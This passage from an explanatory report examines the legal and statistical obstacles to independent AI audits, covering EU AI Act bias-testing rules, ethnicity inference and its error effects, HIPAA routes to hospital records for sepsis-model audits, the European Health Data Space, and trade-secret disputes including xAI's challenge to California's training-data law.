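| Provider of a high-risk system | Yes | Yes |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | No | Yes |
| Provider or deployer of any other AI system or model | No | Yes |
| Independent auditor | No | No |

The six conditions apply to everyone Article 4a covers. For the newly included organisations, the bias must be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. Their permission is not limited to development datasets, so an employer can now test a hiring tool's real decisions, and Breeze could test its matches. But the new paragraph does not require anyone to look for bias, so a deployer can leave its tool untested unless another law requires a test.

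Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias, but *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, notes that the high-risk obligations for many systems will not apply until December 2027. The permission to process special category data already applies, so providers can prepare. EDRi also complains that the Omnibus weakens or complicates the safeguards for this data. In January 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS had asked that such processing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited in scope, according to the National Law Review. The final text requires strict necessity in every case, but it extends the permission to a very large number of organisations.

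Article 4a gives an independent auditor no permission of its own, because the auditor is neither the provider nor the deployer of the system under audit. The article also does not let a company pass on its ethnicity records, because the fourth condition bars access by other parties. An auditor hired by the company has a stronger case for access. If it works on the company's instructions, it is a processor, and the GDPR's definition of a "third party" excludes processors. But Article 4a uses the term "other parties", and a cautious lawyer would assume that this includes an outside audit firm. An employer and the supplier of its hiring tool may now each test for bias, but the same condition bars them from sharing their ethnicity data with each other.

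A company can still calculate the selection rate for each group itself and give the auditor the totals, which are not personal data if the groups are large enough. The auditor then has to trust the company's labels and arithmetic, which a regulator has more power to check. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises some AI systems, can inspect a company's data, and the Omnibus lets it appoint independent auditors to help.

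### The case against collecting more sensitive data

It is not obvious that the EU should have created the permission. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius write in *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination*, a summary of their 2023 paper, that they kept changing their minds. Their main argument in favour is that organisations could test their own systems. Equality regulators would also benefit, but researchers would benefit only if companies shared the data. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius add that public testing might increase trust in AI systems, but they do not find this argument particularly strong.

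One argument against the permission is that holding the data does harm even if nobody looks at them. Europe's two highest courts accept that merely storing personal data can interfere with fundamental rights, and many people would dislike knowing that an employer had their religion on file. Another argument is that stored data can leak or be used for new purposes. An extreme example is the Netherlands under Nazi occupation, where the population register recorded religion and ethnicity, which made it easy to compile lists of Jewish residents. A temporary sample at one company is far less dangerous than a national register, but thousands of companies may now build such samples.

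The authors also worry that firms could collect sensitive data for other reasons and call it an audit. A company that has the data may still not know how to correct the bias it finds, and methods for doing so were still immature when they wrote. They quote the researchers Agathe Balayn and Seda Gürses, who warn that efforts to remove bias may increase data collection about the groups most vulnerable to surveillance.

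Article 4a's rules on deletion, security and access answer some of these objections. The article does less to stop companies from using an audit as a pretext, because the company that might misuse the data also holds them, and the fourth condition denies access to most of the people who might notice. The Commission's separate GDPR proposal would not help those people. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* describes a new legal ground for processing sensitive data that a company cannot feasibly remove from an AI system, which is a different problem from collecting such data for a test.

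### Inferring groups from names and addresses

An auditor who cannot ask people for their ethnicity can estimate it. The best-known American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines two sources: how common a surname is in each group, and where members of each group live. If $s$ is a surname, $d$ a district and $g$ a group, the probability that a person belongs to that group is

$$P(g \mid s,d) = \frac{P(g \mid s)\,P(d \mid g)}{\sum_h P(h \mid s)\,P(d \mid h)}$$

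where the sum runs over all groups $h$. Suppose half the people with a certain surname belong to a minority, and the other half to the majority. If 2% of the country's minority population lives in the applicant's district, but only 0.5% of its majority population, the probability that the applicant belongs to the minority rises from 50% to 80%. The formula assumes that, within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

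The method depends on official tables of surnames and ethnicity, which the US census provides and many European countries lack. Surnames can hint at religion but not at disability. They also don't distinguish a person's actual background from how others perceive it. The EU Court of Justice held in 2017 that a single criterion cannot determine a person's ethnic origin, so a surname is weak evidence of it. But if a recruiter or hiring tool reacts to a foreign-sounding name, the impression the name gives may be what the auditor wants to study.

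Article 9 also applies to inferred ethnicity, because its prohibition covers data "revealing" ethnic origin. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that an organisation may not infer its applicants' ethnicity without an exception. The Court of Justice took a similarly broad view in 2022, when it held that a spouse's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation. A company can now infer ethnicity under Article 4a if it meets the conditions, but an independent auditor in the EU needs another exception, such as a national research law.

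### How wrong labels change the measured gap

Suppose an auditor has divided applicants into an inferred minority and an inferred majority. A share $a$ of the inferred minority really belongs to the minority, and a share $b$ of the inferred majority really belongs to the majority. The tool advances true minority applicants at a rate $r_1$ and true majority applicants at a rate $r_0$. If, within each true group, wrongly labelled people do as well as correctly labelled ones, the auditor will measure these rates:

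$$\text{inferred minority} = a\,r_1 + (1-a)\,r_0$$

$$\text{inferred majority} = b\,r_0 + (1-b)\,r_1$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives

$$\text{measured gap} = (a+b-1)(r_0 - r_1)$$

The errors mix the two groups and make them look more alike. With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.9$, the measured gap is 0.7 times the true one, so a gap of 10 percentage points appears as 7. If the tool actually advances 40% of the majority and 30% of the minority, the auditor measures 39% and 32%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.82 instead of the true 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, so the labelling errors alone would lift this tool above that threshold.

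Gaps are harder to measure for small minorities. If a group makes up 5% of applicants and the method labels 90% of each true group correctly, most of the people it labels as members of the minority actually belong to the majority. Then $a$ is only about 0.32, and a 10-point gap appears as about 3 points.

An auditor who knows $a$ and $b$ can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by $a+b-1$, although this also magnifies any random error. To estimate $a$ and $b$, the auditor needs a sample of similar people whose real group membership is known. Similarly, Van Bekkum writes that when a method generates substitute labels for sensitive data, checking those labels probably still requires some of the sensitive data.

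The correction fails when labelling errors depend on outcomes. For example, an audit might cover 300 applicants with names typical of the minority and 600 with names typical of the majority, with the same error rates as before. If the tool reacts only to the name and advances 30% of the first set and 40% of the second, the auditor measures a gap of 10 points. The true gap is 7 points, because some minority applicants benefit from majority-sounding names and some majority applicants are disadvantaged by minority-sounding ones. Dividing by 0.7 would give a gap of about 14 points, twice the true figure. Errors can also hide a gap if the method tends to miss the minority applicants whom the tool treats worst.

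The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not ask taxpayers their race, so *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) estimated it from first names, surnames and addresses. The study covered about 148 million returns, of which the IRS had audited about 780,000. It calculated the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers in two ways. The first weighted each return by the probability that the taxpayer was Black, which tends to understate the gap because it mixes the groups. The second corrected for the mixing, but it overstates the gap if, among taxpayers of the same race, those with names and addresses more typical of Black Americans are audited more. A comparison with North Carolina voter records, in which people state their own race, supported the view that the true gap lay between the two estimates.

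The IRS audited Black taxpayers at an estimated 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Even the lower figure is far too large to be explained by imperfect race labels, and in May 2023 the head of the IRS told the Senate that the agency's own initial findings supported the conclusion. A range that wide would be much less useful for testing a hiring tool whose true gap is a few percentage points.

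## Health privacy rules and audits of medical AI

American hospitals usually ask patients their race, so auditors of medical AI there can often use those answers instead of guessing race from surnames. But the records are hard to get because HIPAA, the 1996 US health privacy law, limits how hospitals and insurers disclose protected health information, meaning health information that identifies a patient or could reasonably be used to identify one.

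HIPAA covers health plans, clearinghouses that process billing data, and care providers that handle standard transactions, such as insurance claims, electronically. It also covers their business associates, which are contractors that handle patient records for them. A company whose software reads a hospital's records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is normally a business associate. HHS, the US health department, says a business associate may de-identify a hospital's records only if its contract with the hospital allows it. A software company may therefore need its customers' permission to help an auditor, and the auditor may find it quicker to ask a hospital directly.

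HIPAA lets a hospital refuse an outside auditor's request for patient records. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), HIPAA requires a hospital to disclose records only to patients who request their own and to HHS when it investigates compliance. HIPAA permits several other disclosures, but an auditor who wants to use them still needs the hospital's agreement, unless another law or a court orders the disclosure.

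### Routes to patient records

| Route | Who must agree | What the auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Patient authorisation | Each patient and the hospital | Patients who refuse or can't be reached |
| Contract as business associate | The hospital | Freedom to use the records beyond the contract |
| Waiver by a review board | The board and the hospital | Reuse of the records for other purposes |
| Limited data set | The hospital | Names, record numbers and contact with patients |
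| De-identified data | The hospital, and an expert if it uses one | Often exact dates, small areas and parts of the notes |
| Disclosure to a health oversight agency | The agency and usually the hospital | Control over what to investigate |

Authorisation works for a small study of willing patients but poorly for a sepsis audit. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, so the auditor would have to find representatives for many of the patients who matter most. HIPAA has a separate provision for research on dead patients' records, which requires only assurances from the researcher, but those records alone can't show how often the tool raises false alarms.

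A hospital can instead hire the auditor as a business associate. The hospital may use its records for quality assessment if the study's main purpose is not to produce generalizable knowledge, according to the definition reprinted in Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a law firm's guide. The auditor can then see identifiable records and check whether an alarm works on that hospital's wards. If the main aim is to learn whether the alarm works across the country, the project is research, and different rules govern its access to records.

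For research, a review board can waive authorisation. HHS's *Research* gives three criteria: the risk to privacy must be minimal, the study must be impracticable without the waiver, and it must be impracticable without the protected information. The researcher must plan how to protect the identifiers and destroy them as early as possible, and promise in writing not to reuse the records except in a few permitted cases. An audit of 40,000 hospital stays should easily meet the second criterion. According to the eCFR's *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization or opportunity to agree*, the source of funding does not matter, so a commercial audit firm could use this route if its work counts as research. The firm may inspect records at the hospital beforehand to see whether the study is feasible, as long as it takes none of them away.

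HIPAA requires neither patients' authorisation nor a board's approval for a limited data set. The hospital removes direct identifiers, and the auditor signs a data use agreement promising not to identify or contact anyone and to report any misuse. The set can still include dates, towns and ZIP codes, as d3rx's *HIPAA Limited Data Set (45 CFR 164.514(e))* explains. A hospital may disclose it for research, public health or its own operations. Patients can ask for a list of certain disclosures of their records, but limited data sets don't go on it, which saves the hospital some paperwork. However, the set has no record numbers, so the hospital has to match it to any other source, such as the software company's logs, before giving it to the auditor.

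Health oversight agencies can receive identifiable records without patients' agreement for audits and investigations that the law authorises. The definition of such an agency includes its contractors, according to Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. A regulator could therefore hire an outside auditor, who could see the same records as its own staff. *Permitted Uses and Disclosures*, a US government fact sheet, gives the example of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asking a hospital for records to find out whether an implanted device is harming patients. The FDA regulates some medical AI as devices, so it could make a similar request about an algorithm.

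HIPAA also lets a hospital send identifiable records to the maker of an FDA-regulated product to monitor the product's safety and effectiveness. An independent auditor can't use that provision to check the same product, so the maker, which has an interest in a good result, has an easier legal route to the evidence.

### What de-identification removes

Once a hospital has de-identified its records, HIPAA no longer restricts them. An auditor can then use the records without an agreement and publish them so that others can check the results. The same records might still be personal data under the GDPR, which has no list of identifiers whose removal is enough to make data anonymous.

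HIPAA does have such a list. The method known as Safe Harbor requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier, which apply to patients and to their relatives, employers and household members:

- names
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover
- all parts of dates except the year, and exact ages over 89
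- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers
- web addresses and IP addresses
- biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints
- full-face photographs
- any other unique number, characteristic or code

If the hospital knows that the remaining information could identify someone, it must remove that information too. HHS gives the example of a record that lists a patient's occupation as former president of the state university. The hospital would have to remove the occupation, even though the list does not name it. The hospital must also find and remove identifiers in the free text of doctors' notes, but it can leave in the doctors' names.

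The alternative is expert determination, in which someone with suitable statistical knowledge must find and document that the risk of the expected recipient identifying a patient is very small. HHS sets no numerical limit on that risk and doesn't require the expert to hold a particular degree. The expert looks at how unusual each record is and what other data the recipient could match it with. By estimates that HHS cites, date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code together single out more than half of US residents, while year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code single out about 0.04%. The expert can delete the risky details or make them less precise, and keep the ones the audit needs.

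An audit of a sepsis alarm needs exact times more than any other data. Suppose a doctor orders antibiotics at 14:00, the alarm goes off at 15:00, and the patient meets the clinical definition of sepsis at 17:00. With exact times, the auditor can see that the alarm came two hours before the sepsis but an hour after the doctor acted. Safe Harbor leaves only the year of each event in the records, so the case would look like a useful warning.

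The result of an audit can depend on whether the data show when each event in a patient's care happened. Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals and health systems use, sells a widely used sepsis model. When researchers tested it using only data from before patients received treatment or medical tests, it did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The researchers could not have run that test without knowing when those events happened.

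An expert could solve much of this by replacing dates with minutes since admission. HHS treats the minutes between events in a hospital as a lower-risk detail because few people have the data to match them with a name. Another method, used in MIMIC, a public database of intensive care records, is to shift all of one patient's dates by the same random amount. Both methods preserve the order of each patient's events but remove the real dates, so the auditor can't tell whether an alarm got worse after a software update or during a winter flu wave unless the hospital adds a label such as "before update".

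Removing locations causes a different problem, because it averages places together. Suppose an area with one three-digit ZIP prefix contains ten neighbourhoods with equal numbers of sepsis cases. The alarm misses 30% of cases in nine of them and 60% in the tenth. The rate for the whole area is

$$0.9 \times 30\% + 0.1 \times 60\% = 33\%$$

The alarm fails twice as often in one neighbourhood, but an auditor who compares the whole three-digit ZIP code area with another where the failure rate is 30% sees a difference of three percentage points. Rural areas are also hard to audit because hospitals using Safe Harbor must replace 17 ZIP code prefixes with 000. HHS lists these prefixes because their areas had 20,000 or fewer residents in the 2000 census.

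A limited data set avoids most of this by keeping towns and full ZIP codes. If the auditor needs counties and the hospital has only street addresses, a business associate may convert the addresses, as HHS's *Limited Data Set* confirms. An expert could also approve two files if nobody could combine them to identify patients. One would have precise locations and broad age groups, and the other would have precise ages and broad locations. The auditor could then study region and age separately but not together.

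### How researchers obtained the data for three audits

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) is the best-known audit of a medical algorithm. It examined commercial software that picks patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the extra-care programme if the software placed them in roughly the top 3% by risk.

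At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. If equally sick patients had received equal scores, the share of automatically selected patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. The software predicted future healthcare costs as a stand-in for need and did not use race as an input. But hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of illnesses. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so an auditor who had checked only their accuracy would have found little wrong.

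The researchers worked with the hospital, which had the software's scores and patients' insurance claims, test results and self-reported race. A review board at a non-profit academic health system approved the study. The researchers contacted the software's manufacturer only after they had finished, and they signed no confidentiality agreement that limited what they could report. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Predicting a mixture of health and cost instead of cost alone reduced the bias by 84% on one measure.

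Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish the patient records, so they released an artificial dataset and their code. But their main result could probably have been reproduced from records de-identified under Safe Harbor. They compared a score based on one year's claims with health and costs in the next year, and Safe Harbor keeps the year in dates. The hospital would only have had to link each patient's scores, claims and test results before removing the record numbers.

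University of Michigan researchers needed much finer timing for their audit, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). They tested the first version of Epic's model, which calculated a score every 15 minutes, on 38,455 stays at the university's own hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Its AUROC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

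The model raised alerts for 6,971 hospital stays, of which 843, or about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. Only 183 of the 843 correct alerts were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time. The researchers excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened, so an auditor who had only the year of each event could not have reproduced the 843 or the 183.

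The two AUROC figures differed partly because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The Michigan definition is more useful to a hospital buying an early warning system, because the hospital wants to know about sepsis its doctors have not yet noticed.

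Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new model beat the old one at every site, with an AUROC that ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The range was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

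The result is much better for Epic, but the alarm still produces many false alerts. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would begin within 12 hours. The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on those scores. That excluded 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. All four health systems had tuned the model on their own patients, so the results may not apply to a hospital that uses it untuned.

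Review boards at all four sites approved the study and waived consent. Each site analysed its own records, and the researchers combined only the results. This let them cover more patients than any one hospital could, without any site receiving another's records. They also tested for differences by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major unexplained ones.

None of these teams had to ask the developer for patient records, but all of them needed a hospital's cooperation, so an auditor without a hospital partner can't easily copy their methods. Even one partner may not be enough, because hospitals differ so much. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that earlier outside tests of Epic's first model produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

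### Health chatbots outside HIPAA

Many people now ask chatbots medical questions, and HIPAA usually doesn't cover what they write. Its protections depend on who holds the information, and a company that offers a chatbot directly to the public is normally not a care provider, an insurer, or a "business associate" that handles records for one. If a patient downloads a blood test result from a hospital's website and pastes it into such a chatbot, HIPAA protects the hospital's copy but not the chatbot company's. If the hospital offers its patients the same model and the company runs it as the hospital's business associate, HIPAA protects the conversation.

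A consumer chatbot company therefore can't usually cite HIPAA to refuse an auditor. Other laws may still limit what it can share. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises, and Washington State generally requires consent before a company shares consumer health data beyond what its service needs. HIPAA's procedures, such as a review board's waiver, also don't apply, so the auditor has to negotiate terms from scratch.

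### The European Health Data Space

The EU is building a system that will give hospitals much less freedom to refuse requests for health data. Regulation (EU) 2025/327, which created the European Health Data Space, has been in force since March 2025. Its rules on secondary use, meaning the use of health data for purposes other than treating the patient, will apply to most kinds of data from 26 March 2029 and to genetic and clinical trial data from 26 March 2031.

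Each member state must set up a health data access body. Applicants ask this body for a permit and explain their purpose, the data they need and the safeguards. The body normally has three months to decide and can take three more. If it grants the permit, hospitals, insurers and other holders must supply the data, which include health records, reimbursement claims and readings from medical devices. The permitted purposes include scientific research that improves the quality or safety of care, and the regulation lists training, testing and evaluating algorithms as examples.

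The applicant works with the data in a secure processing environment instead of receiving a copy, and can take out only results that contain no personal data. The access body supplies anonymised data where they are enough for the purpose, so an applicant who wants pseudonymised records must explain why. An applicant auditing a sepsis alarm would explain that it needs to follow individual patients from hour to hour.

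People can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and they can later change their minds. National law may allow exceptions for some public-interest work by public bodies and those working for them. If a share $q$ of sepsis patients has opted out, and the alarm missed a share $m$ of the remaining cases, the true miss rate must lie between

$$(1-q)\,m \quad \text{and} \quad (1-q)\,m + q$$

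If 5% of people opt out and the measured rate is 30%, the true rate is between 28.5% and 33.5%. If 30% of a minority group opts out and its measured rate is also 30%, its true rate is between 21% and 51%, a range too wide for the auditor to tell whether the alarm treats the group's members fairly. These are the extremes, but the auditor can't rule them out without knowing something about the people who opted out.

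An independent auditor could probably use the system for some audits. Any person or organisation can apply, and the hospital does not choose who examines its data. The regulation provides the exception that Article 9 of the GDPR requires for health data, although the auditor still needs an ordinary lawful basis. Permit holders must publish their results within 18 months of finishing, which makes unwelcome findings harder to hide.

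The auditor would have to present the audit as research that benefits patients or the health system. A study of how well sepsis alarms work in several hospitals should qualify, but a certificate that one company commissions for its marketing might not. The access body can also restrict or refuse access to data that contain trade secrets if the holder raises the issue and no safeguard would protect the secrets adequately.

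A permit also covers only data, not software. If a hospital has stored an alarm's past scores in its patient records, the auditor can probably obtain them along with the outcomes and repeat the Michigan study. If it hasn't, the auditor needs the developer to let the model run inside the secure environment, and the regulation doesn't oblige the developer to agree. An audit like the one by Obermeyer and colleagues would be harder still because, although the claims and diagnoses would be available, many European hospitals don't record ethnicity.

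## Trade secrets, contracts and company refusals

The developer of a sepsis alarm can refuse to let auditors examine its model even after a hospital has agreed to share its patients' records. Developers usually justify this by saying the model is a trade secret. Unlike the patients' privacy, that secret belongs to the company. Trade secret law lets the company sue people who steal or leak the secret, but it doesn't stop the company from sharing it with an auditor.

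### What counts as a trade secret

Companies don't register trade secrets as they do patents, so nobody tests a claim of secrecy until it reaches a court or a regulator. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), information is a trade secret only if it is valuable, the company takes reasonable steps to protect it, and people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it.

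The US Defend Trade Secrets Act, also from 2016, has nearly the same test.

The weights of a closed model easily pass both tests, since a rival who had them could run the model without paying to train it. A company that publishes its weights can no longer claim them as a trade secret, although its source code and training data may still qualify.

Training data are harder to classify. A public web page is not secret, but a particular selection of public pages can be, because the Directive also protects the "precise configuration and assembly" of known components. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, claims trade secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them. It argues that rivals who learned its sources would immediately acquire the ones they lacked. To protect these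 details, xAI makes its employees sign confidentiality terms, gives each of them only the datasets they need, and ends that access when a project no longer requires it.

A finding about a model's faults has a weaker claim to trade secret protection. News that a hiring tool rejects too many older applicants would drive customers away from its maker, but it wouldn't help a rival build a better tool. The Directive also protects people who reveal a trade secret to expose wrongdoing, provided they act in the general public interest. The narrower American Act protects people who report a suspected violation of law in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but not an auditor who publishes the secret.

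Trade secret law rarely prevents black-box tests. The EU Trade Secrets Directive treats studying and testing a publicly available product as a lawful way to learn its secrets, and American law also allows reverse engineering. An auditor can therefore send a public chatbot thousands of questions to work out how it behaves, unless a contract forbids it.

### Showing a secret to an auditor

A company keeps its trade secret protection when it shows the secret to an auditor who has agreed to keep it confidential. The law requires only reasonable precautions, and companies already share secrets with employees, suppliers and lawyers under such agreements.

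Developers have even shown training data to people who were suing them. Three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, over its use of books for training. In February 2025, both sides proposed inspection rules to the court in the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025). The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts would work in a secure room, on a computer without internet access, and leave phones and cameras outside. They could take notes but not copy data into them. To take an excerpt away, they would have to save it in a special folder, and Anthropic would have five business days to hand it over or object.

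In a separate copyright case, inspectors of OpenAI's training data also had to use an isolated computer in a secure room, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). A court later ordered OpenAI to hand over a complete training dataset. The court kept details such as the dataset's size under seal, according to a summary by the law firm Debevoise, *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up as AI Developer Ordered to Produce Training Data* (2025).

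Courts can let the lawyers of someone suing a company see its confidential data, under orders that limit how they use it. An auditor is usually less of a threat than those lawyers, so the company can't easily argue that no outsider could safely see the data. But a court can punish people who break its orders, while a company that hires an auditor usually has only a contract to rely on.

The Anthropic rules would also need changes to suit an audit. The computer came with the programming language Python and four add-on packages, and inspectors had to request other software five days ahead. All notes about the data were highly confidential, so an auditor under the same rules could find thousands of medical records in the training data and be unable to tell the public. An audit contract must therefore state which findings the auditor may publish. Redaction is a common compromise, and the 2026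 investigation of the OpenAI hacking incident involved it.

Companies still have good reasons to worry about leaks. Trade secret law no longer protects a secret once it is generally known, and a small non-profit auditor that leaked one could never pay for the damage. Suppose a model cost $500 million to train, and the company thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the weights will leak during an audit. If a leak would destroy the whole investment, the expected loss is $500,000, which may be more than the audit costs.

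A secure room protects large files much better than short facts, because an inspector can't memorise billions of weights but can remember that a company licensed data from a certain publisher. Auditors also work for several clients and change jobs, and a company that suspects a rival has learned something from one of them may struggle to prove it. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI lost a lawsuit over its former employees because it had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information. OpenAI may have done nothing wrong, but a company that expects such cases to be hard to win will prefer not to share the information.

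Developers also hold some secrets that belong to others. A developer that licenses a publisher's archive may have promised not to show it to third parties, so an auditor would need permission from both the developer and the publisher. Developers could avoid this problem by negotiating an exception for audits when they license the data.

### A credit score and a claim of secrecy

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to give the customer, known in the case as CK, meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to this information when an automated decision significantly affects them. Dun & Bradstreet replied that trade secrecy excused it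 from telling her more than it already had.

An Austrian court ruled against the company in 2019, but Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce the ruling. The information the company had given CK was also puzzling, because it suggested that her credit standing was very good. A second court appointed an expert, who concluded that she should receive her own data, the formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted her to get a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the company's account.

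The second court then referred the case to the Court of Justice of the EU, which decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. It held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula would not meet the requirement. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

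If a company believes the information contains a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because an authority or court has to weigh each case separately.

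The ruling helps auditors only indirectly, because the right belongs to the person affected by the decision. An auditor could ask several hundred rejected customers to request explanations and compare the replies. If many replies mentioned a recent change of address, the auditor would learn something about the scoring rule. But the company would write the explanations, and only an authority or court could demand the formula to check them.

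The right is also limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it. A hiring tool that gives recruiters one piece of information among many might fall outside the right.

An auditor could still cite the ruling against a company that treats a trade secret claim as sufficient reason to refuse access. The DSA has a comparable arrangement. If a platform objects to a researcher's request on trade secret grounds, a national authority decides. Where no such law applies, an independent auditor has no right of access for a court to weigh against the company's secrecy.

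### What regulators can see under the AI Act

The AI Act gives regulators access to material that companies can refuse to show an independent auditor.

| Material | Who can obtain it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Training, validation and testing data of a high-risk system | National market surveillance authority | The authority needs the data for its work |
| Source code of a high-risk system | National market surveillance authority | The authority needs the code to assess compliance, and checks based on data and documents were not enough |
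| A general-purpose AI model, including its source code | European Commission or experts it appoints | Documents were not enough to assess compliance, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
| Summary of a general-purpose model's training content | Anyone | None |

National market surveillance authorities check whether products comply with EU rules. For many high-risk systems, including hiring tools, the duties they will enforce do not apply until December 2027. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, are already in force. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access to its model.

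Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it once they no longer need it. An expert who examines a model for the Commission may therefore know why it fails but be unable to publish the details. These duties make it easier for companies to hand over their secrets, but the public has to trust the regulator's conclusions.

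An independent auditor can still benefit from these powers. If black-box tests suggest that a hiring tool discriminates, the auditor can complain to the market surveillance authority, which can examine the training data. The authority decides whether to investigate and does not have to show the auditor what it finds.

The public summary contains much less. According to the Act's preamble, it should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, with due regard for trade secrets. The Commission's template, published in July 2025, requires a provider to name the large public datasets it used. The provider must also list the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken, though smaller companies can list fewer. It gives the amount of text as one of three ranges. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text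 that a model processes), so two datasets in it can differ in size by a factor of 10,000.

A newspaper can use such a list to find out whether a developer took much of its website, but an auditor can't use it to measure how often the training data link women with low-paid jobs, because the summary contains none of the training text. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish the summary.

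### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data since January 2026. The newsletter article *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 required topics, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data include personal information, and how the developer cleaned the data. Developers have interpreted these requirements loosely. OpenAI's summary, for example, uses broad categories such as public material, data from partners and information from users.

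xAI sued to block the law on 29 December 2025. The next day it published a short summary that, by its own account, reveals no trade secrets, but it fears that California will demand more. It argues that the law takes its property without compensation, forces it to speak and is too vague to follow.

The property argument relies partly on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case in which the US Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property. But the Court also found no taking where a company had submitted data to the government knowing that officials might disclose it. California can argue that developers now know the terms for offering a model there. xAI can answer that AB 2013 also covers models released as early as 2022, more than two years before the law existed.

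On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He found xAI's description of its secrets too general, according to *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) by PPC Land, a marketing news site. xAI had argued that differences between developers' datasets matter, but it had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle. He also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech, but this was not enough to block the law at that stage.

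xAI appealed, and the federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, heard the case on 18 November 2026. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The duty to publish summaries remains in force, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeal is over. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, but it could affect other laws too. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling that would undermine AI disclosure rules across the country.

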